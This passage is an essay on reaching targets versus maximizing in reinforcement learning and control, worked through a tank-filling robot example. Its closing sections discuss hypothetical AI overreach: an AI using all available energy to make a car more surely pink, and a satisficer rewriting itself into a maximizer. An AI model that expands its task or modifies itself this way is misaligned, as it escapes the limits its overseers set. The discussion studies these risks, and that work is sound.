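where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, V is its estimated value, and γ is a discount on later rewards. If the episode terminates at s′, the algorithm sets V(s′) to zero. If time merely ran out, it keeps the estimate. *rl-triton* (2026), a more recent library, follows the same convention. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls it a common mistake to treat a time limit used only for training as a real ending, since the agent then ignores the rewards it could have gone on to collect.

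Mathematically, a terminal state is equivalent to one that the system never leaves and that yields no further reward. This corresponds to the process ending, as when someone carries the tank away. If the real process continues, the agent may learn to arrive in a condition that causes trouble afterwards. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car that has to complete a set number of laps as quickly as possible. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, it doesn't matter that the car is about to crash, because in the model the crash "will never happen", although on a real track it would. If the finish only truncates the episode, the agent learns to drive as though the race were still going on, which is slower but safer.

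A robot trained on the leaking tank could have a similar problem. If every episode ends at nine litres, getting there with no pours left is worth as much as getting there with three, so the robot has no reason to save any for topping up. It also gets no practice with a full tank, so if nobody switches it off after it has filled a real one, its training gives it no particular reason to wait rather than pour again. A designer who wants it to wait could program it to shut down at nine litres, or continue the training episodes past that point and penalize overflows. If the tank has to stay full, the episodes must also reward keeping it full and run long enough for the leak to matter.

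## Is reaching a target just another kind of maximization?

Suppose the robot gets one point if it fills the tank without an overflow, and nothing otherwise. A robot that maximizes its points will fill the tank whenever it can and have no reason to prefer ten litres to nine. So it isn't obvious that a capture basin describes anything a maximizer couldn't do.

Control engineers often set the problem up this way. Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2014), in *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes*, write the probability of reaching a target safely within T steps as an expected score:

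E[ Σ 1_C(x(j)) · Π 1_K∖C(x(i)) ]

The sum runs over the steps j from 0 to T, and the product runs over the steps i before j. The function 1_C equals one at states in the target and zero elsewhere, while 1_K∖C equals one at states allowed but outside the target. The product therefore stays at one until the robot finishes or overflows the tank. A run through zero, three, six and nine litres scores one point when it reaches nine, and nothing the robot does afterwards changes that score.

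Kariotoglou and colleagues find the best policy by working backwards. A state in the target has value one, a forbidden state has value zero, and any other state has the highest expected value that an action can lead to. If each pour delivers exactly what the robot chose, every value is either zero or one. Taking the highest value is then the same as checking whether any action leads to a state with value one, which is the backward calculation of the capture basin.

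Most methods for planning over many steps assume that the total score is a sum of separate rewards. This score isn't, because each term depends on what happened before it. But if the run ends as soon as the robot fills or overflows the tank, the product is no longer needed, and the robot can earn one point on reaching the target.

### Turning the best plan into a target

The translation also works in the other direction. Let N(x) be the fewest pours that can fill the tank from level x. It is 3 at zero litres, 2 at three litres, 1 at six and 0 at nine. The robot can complete the task from level x if it has at least N(x) pours left. If we plot N with the level along the bottom and the number of pours up the side, the capture basin consists of the points on or above the graph, a set called the epigraph of N. Up to four pours, it contains the same 37 states as the backward calculation. We can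 also read N(x) off the basin, as the height of its lowest point at level x.

Aubin proves the same for continuous systems in his 1999 lecture notes. The states that can reach a target by time T are those whose minimal time is at most T. He also extends the result to costs other than time, by adding a budget to the state. The budget falls as the system runs up costs at a rate l, and the system may stop at any moment if it can still afford a final charge u. The capture basin of this enlarged problem is the epigraph of

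V(x) = inf [ u(x(t)) + ∫ l ds ]

where the integral runs from 0 to t, and the infimum is over all trajectories from x and all stopping times t. (Aubin's version also allows for discounting.) If l is always one, and the final charge is zero in the target and infinite elsewhere, V is the minimal time. If l is the system's speed, V is the length of the shortest route.

Suppose a two-litre pour into the tank uses one unit of energy and a three-litre pour uses two. Filling an empty tank in four pours takes at least five units of energy, with three two-litre pours and one three-litre pour. An empty tank with four pours left is therefore in the basin if it has five units of energy, but not if it has four.

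The same idea works when the costs never end. Aubin and Frankowska (1995), in *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions*, study how to minimize the total discounted cost of systems that run forever. There is no target, so the viability kernel takes the place of the capture basin. We can picture the budget as a bank account that earns interest at the discount rate and pays the costs as they arise. The kernel contains the opening balances that can last forever, and the smallest of these is the minimum discounted cost. At five per cent interest, a cost of one unit a year needs an opening balance of 20. When time moves in discrete steps, their algorithm finds the minimum by starting from a low estimate and raising it round by round.

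The epigraph is also useful when the minimal time jumps, as it does just above eight litres, where even a two-litre pour overflows the tank. *Optimal times for constrained nonlinear control problems without local controllability* (1997) handles such jumps in constrained continuous systems by treating the epigraph of the minimal-time function as a viability kernel.

Engineers now use the translation to train robots. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) adds two variables to the state, one for the remaining budget and one that records whether the system has ever been unsafe. The paper proves that the original system reaches its goal safely and within budget if and only if the enlarged system reaches an enlarged goal. Its algorithm learns a policy for every budget and then looks for the smallest budget that works. In simulations, the algorithm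 reached goals about as often as existing methods, at up to 57 per cent lower cost.

So a problem about reaching a target can be rewritten as a maximization problem, and a problem about finding the plan that needs the smallest budget can be rewritten as one about reaching a target. Rewriting a goal doesn't make an agent any safer. But rewriting minimization as reaching a target produces a basin for every budget, and minimization returns only when someone looks for the smallest budget that works. An agent that accepts a budget of six units can use any of the eleven successful sequences of pours, while one that must use the smallest budget can use only four, the different orders of three small pours and one large one.

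If targets have an advantage over maximization, it must come from something other than the range of goals each can express. The advantage might be that a target doesn't rank one success above another, that no gain can make up for violating a constraint, or that the work ends once the target is reached.

### Ties among successes

The one-point reward is the same for nine and ten litres, so a maximizer can also be indifferent between successes. But this indifference is easy to lose. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, and Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that the discount factor is typically at least 0.9. At 0.9 a step, filling the tank in three pours is worth 0.73 points and filling it in four is worth 0.66, so the robot prefers pouring three litres three times to the ten other successful sequences. With a small energy penalty instead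 of a discount, it prefers three small pours and one large one.

A designer could protect the ties by rewarding the choice of action directly. If each pour in the table of permitted pours scores zero and every other choice before arrival loses a point, the best policies are exactly those that follow the table. But the designer needs the table to write this reward, and the table depends on what the robot's actions do. A tank at eight litres is one pour away from success if the jug pours two or three litres, but the robot can never complete the task from there if the jug pours three or four, so a reward written for the first jug would be wrong for the second.

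Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. They call a task "modal" if it concerns what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. For each environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way the modal task does, but except in trivial cases no single reward does so in every environment. "Stay where you can still fill the tank" is a modal task, while "Fill the tank" isn't, because it concerns only what happens. A reward of one point for filling the tank expresses that second task whatever jug the robot has.

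For some sets of equally good policies, no single reward that depends only on the current state and action makes exactly those policies optimal. Suppose a robot has one pour left for each of two tanks, both at seven litres. The owner wants the tanks to end up level, and doesn't mind whether that is at nine litres or ten. If the robot keeps no record of the first tank when it fills the second, the reward has to make pouring two litres and pouring three equally good at each tank, or it would rule out one of the acceptable results. But then leaving nine litres in one tank and ten in the other scores just as well.

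*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that such cases exist when a task is a set of acceptable behaviours, though rewards can express many other tasks of this kind. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that several rewards together can pick out any non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. For the two tanks, the simplest remedy is to add the first tank's final level to the state. "Both tanks level" is then an ordinary target, and a reward of one point for reaching it is enough.

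### Constraints and penalties

A constraint rules out overflows no matter how much the robot would gain from them, while a penalty allows them if the gain is large enough. Suppose a robot fills tanks all day, scoring one point for each full tank and losing five for each overflow. If it can fill ten tanks by working carefully, or sixteen by working carelessly and causing one overflow, it scores 10 points by being careful and 11 by being careless. A penalty of a hundred points would make careful work the better choice, unless the robot could fill more than a hundred extra tanks by being careless.

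With a single tank, the most the robot can earn is one point, so a penalty of two points outweighs anything it could gain from an overflow. A fixed penalty can therefore do the work of a constraint if the possible gains have a known ceiling, as they do in a bounded task. If gains can grow without limit, no fixed penalty is large enough. (Even with a ceiling, a small enough chance of an overflow may be worth taking when outcomes are uncertain.)

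So and colleagues give an example in which no weighting of reward against cost produces the right policy. An agent starts at A or B with equal probability. From A, it can reach one goal at a cost of 10 or another at a cost of 20. From B, it can reach a goal at a cost of 30 or give up at no cost. The agent should always reach a goal at the lowest possible cost, which means choosing the lower-cost goal from A and accepting the cost of 30 from B. The designer awards 10 points for the lower-cost goal at A and 20 points for each of the other two, then subtracts the cost multiplied by a weight w. The agent chooses the lower-cost goal from A only if w is above 1, but it reaches the goal from B only if w is below two-thirds.

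The example depends on giving a larger reward for the high-cost goal at A. If all three goals are worth 20 points, any positive weight below two-thirds gives the right policy. A better choice of rewards would work, as So and colleagues accept, but they argue that finding it requires knowing the best policy in advance. In this case, it is enough to know that no goal costs more than 30.

Skalse and Abate have a stronger result about an agent that should keep one expected score above a threshold and, subject to that, make another as high as possible. Apart from a few degenerate cases, no single reward ranks policies by this standard. They prove that a single reward can combine several scores only as a weighted sum, in which enough of one score always makes up for a loss of another.

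Their standard is strict, since the reward has to rank every pair of policies correctly, not just identify the best one. Their reason is that learning algorithms seldom find the best policy in complex environments, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters. Suppose one partly trained robot fills the tank in 90 per cent of runs and overflows it in the other 10, while another fills it in 60 per cent and never overflows it. With one point for success and a two-point penalty for overflowing, the first robot averages 0.7 points and the second 0.6. If the owner allows overflows in at most 5 per cent of runs, only the second robot is acceptable, so the reward ranks the two in the wrong order, even though it correctly ranks a perfect robot highest.

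Some algorithms treat reaching the goal as a requirement, separate from the cost. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a minimum probability of reaching the goal safely and lowers the cost subject to that. In its experiments, costs and failures were both lower than with existing methods. Its test for whether a policy meets this minimum is sufficient but not necessary, so some acceptable policies may fail it.

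### Three rewards for the same tank

Rewards that all lead the robot to fill the tank can lead to very different behaviour afterwards. Suppose a run always lasts the full ten steps. The robot starts with an empty tank and four pours, and reaches nine litres after three of them. We can compare three rewards: one point when the tank first reaches the target, one point for each step that ends with the tank in the target, and one point for each litre poured.

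| Reward | Highest score from an empty tank | Best choice at nine litres with one pour left |
|---|---|---|
| One point on first arrival | 1 | Pouring and waiting are equally good |
| One point for each step in the target | 8 | Wait |
| One point per litre poured | 12 | Pour three litres |

If the robot gets one point when it first reaches the target, nothing it does afterwards changes its score. It can wait, or it can pour again and spill a litre or two. A capture basin also leaves open what the robot does after it reaches the target.

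If the robot earns one point for each step in the target, it protects what it has achieved. It also hurries, because it earns only seven points if the tank takes four pours to fill. If the tank leaks, the robot keeps topping it up for as long as it can. The score can no longer be completed, because a run of a thousand steps could earn 998 points.

A robot rewarded for each litre it pours will empty its last three litres into a tank with room for one, and would carry on if it had more pours. If it is instead rewarded only for the litres in the tank at the end, the highest possible score is ten, and a robot that reaches ten litres has nothing more to gain. (At nine litres, it would still spill a litre to get the tenth, unless the designer forbade overflows.) Getting as much water as possible into one tank is therefore a task in Yudkowsky's sense, even though it involves maximizing.

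A designer can also make the first robot stop by ending the run when it reaches the target or by deducting points for pouring. If the robot loses 0.01 points per pour, waiting becomes the best choice at nine litres. But a three-pour plan then scores 0.97 points and a four-pour plan 0.96, so successful plans of different lengths no longer score the same. Deducting points only for pours after the robot reaches the target avoids this.

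### Who counts as a maximizer?

If every goal can be turned into a reward, then every agent is a maximizer, but only in a sense that tells us very little. Whatever an agent does, we can define a function that equals one for that behaviour and zero for everything else, and the agent maximizes that function. By this standard, a stone lying on the floor is also a maximizer. Skalse and Abate run into the same problem when they consider defining a task as a single desired policy. Any fixed rule that picks one action for each state is optimal for some reward, so on that definition they call the question of whether a reward can express the task "rather trivial".

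Under a narrower definition, an agent is a maximizer if it decides what to do by searching for the action with the highest expected value of a given function, then taking that action. This includes a robot that calculates its expected points for each pour and picks the highest, even if it can never earn more than one point, but not a robot that looks up the permitted pours in a table and tosses a coin to choose between them.

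These two robots might behave identically with an ordinary tank, but they may act differently when the options change. If someone connects a second tap, the robot with the table has no entry for it and goes on pouring as before. The robot that searches for a way to get the most litres will start using the tap once it works out what the tap does.

What an agent is searching for also affects when it can stop. So and colleagues observe that existing methods for reaching a target safely minimize a score, even though any policy that scores zero or less already solves the problem. An agent that needs only a working plan can stop when it finds one, but an agent that wants the best plan has to keep searching unless it knows that nothing could score higher. With the one-point reward, it can also stop if it finds a plan that is certain to succeed, since no plan can earn more than one point. If every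 plan might fail, there may always be a slightly more reliable one to look for.

The narrower definition is harder to apply to a trained neural network. Training adjusts the network to earn more reward, but the finished network might choose its pours without comparing their values. To tell whether it is a maximizer, someone would have to find out how it chooses its pours, because a record of them wouldn't be enough.

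## What becomes of the goal when success is uncertain?

Suppose the jug sometimes jams. Each pour, of two litres or three, now lands with probability 0.9, and otherwise adds nothing but still uses up one of the robot's pours. (If only three-litre pours could fail, a robot at six litres with two pours left could avoid the risk by pouring two litres twice.)

A capture basin either includes a state or excludes it, and when pours can fail, it is unclear which states it should include. If it includes every state from which the robot might succeed, it has the same 37 states as before. One of these is an empty tank with three pours left, where all three pours must succeed. If it includes only the states from which the robot is certain to succeed, it shrinks to the target, because any remaining pour might fail. The target consists of the 10 states, out of 55, in which the tank is already full.

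### Guarantees, best chances and thresholds

The owner could still require certainty but assume a limit on how many pours fail. If at most one pour in four ever fails, an empty tank with four pours left is back in the basin, since three pours of three litres are enough. But the guarantee holds only if the assumption does, and with this jug two or more of the four pours fail about 5 per cent of the time.

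Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues describe the reach-avoid problem as the counterpart of the capture basin for systems with random disturbances. Earlier work on such systems mostly required success with probability one, which they argue can be too strict because a specification often limits only the probability of a bad outcome.

An alternative is to ask for the best possible chance. Let V(x, n) be the highest probability with which any policy can fill the tank from level x with n pours left. Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2015), in *Upper bounds for the reach-avoid probability via robust optimization*, give a general recursion for such probabilities. For the tank, it becomes:

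V(x, n) = 1 if x is in the target

V(x, n) = 0 if x is over ten litres, or short of the target with n = 0

V(x, n) = max over u of Σ P(y | x, u) · V(y, n − 1) otherwise

Here u is the size of the pour, and P(y | x, u) is the probability that it takes the tank from level x to level y. As with the basin, the calculation starts at the target and works backwards.

| Pours left | 0–2 litres | 3–5 litres | 6–8 litres | 9–10 litres |
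|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.972 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.9477 | 0.9963 | 0.9999 | 1 |

At three litres with three pours left, for example, the robot pours three litres. If that first pour succeeds, the robot has two chances to add the last three litres. If the first pour fails, both remaining pours have to succeed. The probability of completing the task is therefore 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.972.

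A threshold turns these probabilities back into a yes-or-no answer. The owner chooses a probability p, and the p-reach-avoid set contains the states from which some policy reaches the target safely with probability at least p. For the tank, these are the states where V is at least p. There are 31 of them if p is 0.9 and 25 if p is 0.95. An empty tank with four pours left is in the first set but narrowly outside the second. If no pour can fail, the p-reach-avoid set is the ordinary capture basin for any p above zero.

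For large systems, V is usually too hard to calculate exactly, but a bound may be enough. Kariotoglou and colleagues construct functions that are never below V, for certain systems with more than 20 state and control variables in total. If such a function is below p at some state, no policy can meet the threshold from there. Other researchers look for functions that certify that a system meets the threshold. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) studies conditions under which a continuous function can do this when there is no deadline.

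### When is a chance good enough?

Suppose the tank holds six litres and the robot can fetch water for extra pours before it starts. With n pours available, its chance of success is 1 − 0.1ⁿ, which is 0.9 for one pour, 0.99 for two and 0.999 for three. If the owner asks for a chance of at least 0.95, two pours are enough, and the robot has no reason to fetch water for a third.

A robot that maximizes the probability of success does have a reason. The third pour raises its chance by 0.009, the fourth by 0.0009, and no number of pours brings it to one. A cost for fetching water would stop it eventually. If each extra pour costs 0.001 points and success is worth one point, the robot stops at three. But if the cost falls to 0.0001 points, it fetches a fourth, whereas the robot with the threshold still needs only two. (All this assumes that the robot can trust its gauge. Doubt about whether the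 tank is already full is a separate reason to keep going.)

With a threshold, it also matters when the threshold applies. Suppose the owner asks for a probability of at least 0.9, starting from an empty tank with four pours. The best policy achieves 0.9477. If the first two pours land, the robot has six litres and two pours left. A robot that applies the threshold afresh here could waste one pour, because the other still gives it a 0.9 chance of success. But a robot that follows this rule has only a 0.875 chance from the start, which is below the threshold, because the higher chance after two good pours was needed to make up for the runs that start badly.

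With the ordinary tank, the robot could choose any action in the table of permitted pours and be sure of success. With a threshold, actions that each look acceptable can combine into a policy whose probability of success is too low. The robot can avoid this by choosing a whole policy at the start, or by keeping a record of how much further its probability of success can fall. That record then becomes part of the state, like the remaining budget in the minimum-cost problem.

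### Learning to meet a threshold

Pan, Wu and colleagues, in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, minimize cost subject to a threshold, but only where some policy can meet it. Elsewhere, their agent should make its chance of success as high as possible. In symbols, the agent looks for the policy π that minimizes

E[ V_c(x) · 1_Xp(x) − P_π(x) · 1_X∖Xp(x) ]

subject to P_π(x) ≥ p for every x in Xp

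where Xp is the p-reach-avoid set, X is the set of all states, V_c(x) is the expected cost from state x, and P_π(x) is the probability of reaching the target safely from x. Each function written with a 1 equals one inside the set named in its subscript and zero outside it. The average is over the states that the policy visits.

In an unfamiliar environment the agent doesn't know Xp, so the algorithm instead uses the states from which its current policy appears to meet the threshold. It also has to estimate the probability of success, and discounting makes this difficult. Pan and colleagues start from a learned value that, after rescaling, is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability. But the value is multiplied by γ for each step before arrival, or by γᵀ for a run that reaches the target in T steps. With γ at 0.999, as in their experiments, a plan that is certain to succeed after 1,000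 steps appears to have only a 37 per cent chance. An agent with a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly conclude that the plan falls short and try to improve it, for instance by arriving sooner at greater cost.

Pan and colleagues therefore divide the value by an estimate of the average of γᵀ over successful runs. The corrected figure was closer to the true probability in a small test problem, and using it led to lower-cost policies in the main experiments. However, it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound, so it may meet the threshold when the true probability doesn't.

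The experiments used simulated systems, including a point robot heading for a goal, a fixed-wing aircraft, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged runner. For the hopper and the runner, random noise disturbed the agent's actions. In these four environments, the tested method's average costs were 16 to 24 per cent lower than those of the next-best method on cost. Under some of the rival methods, the agent kept costs low by staying somewhere safe and not finishing the task, as we would expect when minimizing cost outweighs reaching the target.

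The main experiments set the threshold for the probability of success at 0.5, yet the agents succeeded in about 78 to 94 per cent of runs. This is partly because the algorithm keeps working to raise the probability beyond the threshold, although the problem as stated gives no preference to higher rates. Even where the threshold appears to be met, each update combines a change meant to lower the cost with one meant to raise the probability, removing only the parts that conflict.

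Pan and colleagues also varied the threshold for the hopper. At zero, the agent barely moved, so its cost was low but it seldom reached the target. Thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at a moderate cost. Between 0.8 and 1, the cost rose sharply while the success rate hardly improved.

In *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, Hoshino and Nakahira avoid the discounting problem by setting a deadline. They add the remaining time to the state and freeze the system as soon as it enters the target or a forbidden region. The agent earns one point if the system is in the target at the deadline, and nothing otherwise. Since the score never exceeds one, no discount is needed, and the expected score is exactly the probability of success.

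The combined method begins with ordinary reinforcement learning and gradually adds a penalty for violating the differential equation that the true probability satisfies. It was compared with ordinary reinforcement learning and with training on the equation alone in a one-dimensional test with a known answer, with ten runs of each method. Training on the equation alone failed in six runs, even though the equation appeared to be nearly satisfied. The other two methods found a good policy every time, but ordinary reinforcement learning estimated the probabilities less accurately. The combined method's estimates were about as accurate as those from the successful runs of the equation-only method.

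A harder test involved a car that had to get into a controlled skid without first spinning out or leaving the road. Checked against simulated runs, the estimated probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.0586 for the combined method and about 0.064 to 0.066 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The combined method's estimates were therefore typically off by about 0.24. This may be good enough to distinguish hopeless states from promising ones, but not to tell whether a plan has a 90 or a 95 per cent chance of success.

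### Who chooses the threshold?

Whoever poses a reach-avoid problem has to choose p, the required probability of success, because the mathematics does not determine it. The right choice depends on how bad failure would be and how much effort a better chance is worth. An owner might accept 0.9 if the water is for a garden but reject even 0.99 if it is for a fire engine.

*A decision-theoretic approach to reliable message delivery* finds that, in its setting, the best decision depends heavily on the cost function. It doesn't assume that users are experts at probability, and it notes that there may be too little data to estimate the probabilities reliably. In the tank example, a wrong estimate can change the decision. If each pour actually lands with probability 0.75 rather than 0.9, two pours from six litres give a 0.94 chance of success, below a threshold of 0.95, so a robot that isn't sure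 of the jug's reliability may have a reason to fetch a third pour after all.

Setting p very high, even out of caution, removes much of the difference between a threshold and maximization. At six litres, a threshold of 0.999 requires three pours and a threshold of 0.9999 requires four. A threshold of one can never be met, so an agent that responds to an unmet threshold by raising its chance of success as far as possible would then behave exactly like a maximizer.

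### When no plan is good enough

If an owner asks for a 0.95 chance of filling an empty tank with four pours, the robot can't meet the request, because the best policy achieves 0.9477. The robot could stop, report the problem, accept a lower target, or do the best it can.

Under Pan and colleagues' objective, the agent does the best it can. This is harmless if the robot has only its four pours. If it can fetch more water, a fifth pour raises its chance of success to 0.991, above the threshold of 0.95, so it has no reason to fetch a sixth. The robot may also start fetching water partway through a task that began well. At six litres with two pours left, its chance is 0.99, but if the first pour fails, the chance drops to 0.9 and the robot looks for more water until the chance is above 0.95 again.

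The robot may never stop maximizing, though, if something else keeps its probability of success below the threshold. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that somebody will take the tank away before the robot starts. The robot's chance of success is then below 0.9 however much water it fetches, but each extra pour still raises that chance slightly. A robot with a threshold of 0.95 would therefore have the same reason to keep fetching water as one with no threshold.

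*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) considers when an agent should give up. A dead end is a state from which the goal can't be reached, such as an empty tank with two pours left. In one of the paper's models, failure carries a finite penalty D, and the agent stops and accepts the penalty as soon as the expected cost of continuing is at least D. The paper's example is someone who remembers on the day of a concert in another city that they have a ticket. A business jet would almost certainly get them there in time, but missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so they take a cheaper flight and risk missing a connection.

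For climbers on Everest, no finite penalty for failure seems right, because failure may mean death. Kolobov and colleagues therefore propose a second model, in which the agent considers only the policies that maximize its probability of success and chooses the one with the lowest cost. They prove that the two models recommend the same policies if the penalty D is large enough. They know of no principled way to choose such a D, but 500 was large enough in all their test problems.

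With a smaller D, the agent may give little weight to success. Suppose one action costs 3 units and always reaches the goal, while another costs 1 unit and reaches it half the time. If D is 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so the agent is indifferent between them. A penalty for failure limits the cost the agent will accept, but it doesn't guarantee any particular chance of success.

Maximizing the probability of success doesn't help the robot choose an action once it has reached a dead end, because every action then has zero chance of success. Kolobov and colleagues' second model counts only the costs of successful runs, so it also gives the robot no reason to save water when it has already failed. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a variant that also counts the costs of failed runs, up to the point where the target becomes unreachable. The agent can then take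 a "giving up" action that ends the run.

Another option is to relax the target. If the owner would accept six litres, an agent with an empty tank and four pours has a 0.9963 chance of reaching the target, because only two pours have to succeed. But an agent that chooses how far to relax the target may become a maximizer again. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) discusses a formal version called oversubscription planning, in which the agent achieves as much as possible within a fixed cost limit. The limit bounds the agent's effort, but the agent still has a reason to use as much of it as would improve the result.

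An owner who wants a limited task could avoid this by choosing the fallback in advance. The robot might try for nine litres if it has at least a 0.95 chance of success, otherwise try for six litres with the same threshold, and otherwise stop and report the best chance it could find. None of these instructions requires it to look for more pours. The report is useful because an owner who asked for 0.95 would probably be happy with 0.9477.

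### Intention and maximal probability

Some definitions of having a goal require an agent to maximize its probability of success, not just reach a threshold. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, want to tell whether a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian acted as though it meant to. They start with an agent that has perfect knowledge of its environment, which shows evidence of intending to reach a set of states only if its policy maximizes the probability of reaching them. A robot that could raise its chance of filling the tank by fetching a third pour, but stops after two, therefore shows evidence of not intending to fill it.

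For agents with imperfect knowledge, they replace this test with an "intention quotient":

ρ = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

where P_π is the agent's probability of reaching the states, and P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy under comparison could achieve. If ρ is above a chosen threshold, and the agent's choices make enough difference to the outcome, its behaviour counts as evidence of intention. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, also uses the quotient to assess responsibility for unintended harm.

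If the robot could secure three pours but secures only two, P_π is 0.99, P_max is 0.999 and P_min is zero, so ρ is about 0.991. With a threshold of 0.95, the robot now counts as intending to fill the tank. Cano Córdoba and colleagues introduced the quotient to allow for errors such as faulty sensors and inaccurate models, but with it an agent can also count as intending a goal when it knows how to improve its chances and has no reason to.

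## How does reaching a target compare with satisficing?

An agent that could do better but settles for a result that is good enough is satisficing, a word that the economist Herbert Simon made popular. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, argued that people cannot do the calculations that economists attribute to them, such as giving every possible outcome a value and a probability. He proposed a simpler rule, in which each outcome is either satisfactory or not. The chooser picks out a set S′ of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action a with

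S_a ⊆ S′

where S_a contains everything that might happen if the chooser takes that action. Any action that passes this test is sure to turn out well. There may be several such actions or none, and a chooser who examines them one at a time takes the first that passes.

The set S′ resembles the target set of a capture basin, since all successes count equally in both. Simon's test also resembles one round of the backward calculation. With the worn valve, which may deliver two or three litres, pouring passes the test when the tank contains seven litres but fails it at eight, because the tank might overflow.

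Simon thought that chess players use the rule. On move 20, White might pick out some clearly won positions that could arise by move 30, then look for a move that leads to one of them however Black replies. If White finds other winning positions, White adds them to S′, much as a capture basin grows backwards from its target. Simon tried the method on two positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ lines of play, but he needed to examine fewer than a hundred in each position.

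Simon's rule lacks some features of a capture basin, though. It tests outcomes but not the paths to them. If S′ specifies only the final water level, a robot may flood the kitchen and then bail the tank out to nine litres. A designer can prevent this by making "the floor stayed dry" part of the outcome, but in a capture basin the constraint set already rules out the flooding. Simon's rule also tells the chooser when to stop searching for an action, but not when to stop acting.

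Simon also suggested that people raise their standard for a satisfactory option when such options are easy to find and lower it when they are hard to find. A robot built this way might fill its first tank easily and then raise its target to exactly ten litres, or to two tanks. Simon was describing human behaviour, but a designer who wants a limited task has to keep the target fixed.

Maximizing can even produce a threshold. In Simon's example, someone selling a house sets a minimum price each day. Suppose each day's offer is equally likely to be $10,000 or $20,000, and the seller has to accept whatever comes on the last day. Waiting until the last day then brings $15,000 on average, so the day before, the seller should refuse $10,000 and accept $20,000. With two days left, the average sale price is therefore $17,500. Each day the seller takes any offer that meets the minimum, as a satisficer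 would, but sets the minimums to maximize the average sale price.

### From a cost limit to a target

For some problems, researchers have proved that satisficing is the same as reaching a target or avoiding a forbidden set. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi, 2021) studies two players who take turns moving a token around a graph. Each move adds a number to a total, which one player tries to keep below a limit whatever the other does. The paper gives the example of a robot that has to finish its work within its battery life but doesn't need to find the plan that uses the least power.

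Later costs count for less. With a discount factor d, the total is

w₀ + w₁/d + w₂/d² + …

where w₀ is the cost of the first move, w₁ the cost of the second, and so on. Suppose d is 2, each move costs between zero and five units, and the total has to stay below eight. If the first move costs two units, all the later moves together can add at most five, so the player has already succeeded. Bansal and colleagues add a variable to the state that tracks how much of the limit remains, rescaled after each move. Staying strictly below the limit then becomes a matter of reaching a state from which no future cost could matter. If the total may equal the limit, the player instead has to avoid the states from which it is certain to go over.

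This translation produces a finite problem only when the discount factor is a whole number, so each move must count for at most half as much as the one before. Reinforcement learning usually discounts much less steeply. Where the translation applies, though, it can greatly reduce computation. In tests on about 290 problems, ranging from 3 to more than 50,000 states, the standard method for finding the best total solved only problems with fewer than 200 states, while the threshold method solved much larger ones.

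A threshold can also help agents cooperate. Rajasekaran, Bansal and Vardi, in *Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Satisficing Goals*, describe a game in which the first player can take a modest reward and end the game, or pass the turn to the second player. The second player can then collect a point on every turn, or move on and give the first player a large reward. With a discount factor of 2, the second player's points are worth ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. If the second player maximizes its total, it never moves on, because another turn always adds something. The first player foresees this and takes the modest reward, so the second gets nothing. If the second player wants only a discounted total of 0.75, it can collect two points and move on, and both players may do better.

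### Two values or a threshold

We can limit a goal in two ways that sound alike. The first is to give the agent a utility function that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The second is to let it accept any policy whose chance of success is above a threshold.

*Mild optimization*, an article on the AI alignment reference website Arbital, explains the difference with an AI whose job is to paint one car pink. Its utility is one if at least one car is pink and zero otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. But the AI can't be certain that any particular car is pink, so maximizing this utility gives it a reason to keep painting, just as the robot with the unreliable jug had a reason to keep fetching water. If every plan has a slightly more reliable alternative that takes one more unit of energy, the AI has a reason to use all the energy there is.

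An AI that accepts any policy with at least a 0.95 chance of success has no reason to paint a second car if one attempt is reliable enough. But it may still choose a plan to paint a million cars, because that plan also has more than a 0.95 chance of success.

Arbital proposes *mild optimization* as an alternative to satisficing. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, without working to raise its score slightly further. A threshold rule allows an agent to stop there but doesn't require it to.

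The same is true of a capture basin, although a well-chosen target rules out some of the excess. The tank's target has an upper limit of ten litres, whereas "at least one pink car" has no upper limit. "Exactly one pink car" would set a limit, but if the neighbours already own pink cars, the AI would have to repaint them. A better target is that this car is pink and the AI has painted no others. Even this target doesn't restrict how the AI reaches it, including how much paint it buys and whom it recruits, unless the constraint set covers those things too.

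### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to modify itself is about as dangerous as a maximizer. His satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level. For instance, if it wants nine paperclips on average, it is content with a 90 per cent chance of having made ten. In general,

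E(U, if a maximizer of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists)

because the maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, while the satisficer sometimes takes another. So if the satisficer has a plan that is good enough, turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry out the plan is good enough too. And if the plan is complicated but rewriting itself is simple, rewriting itself is the easier way to meet the standard.

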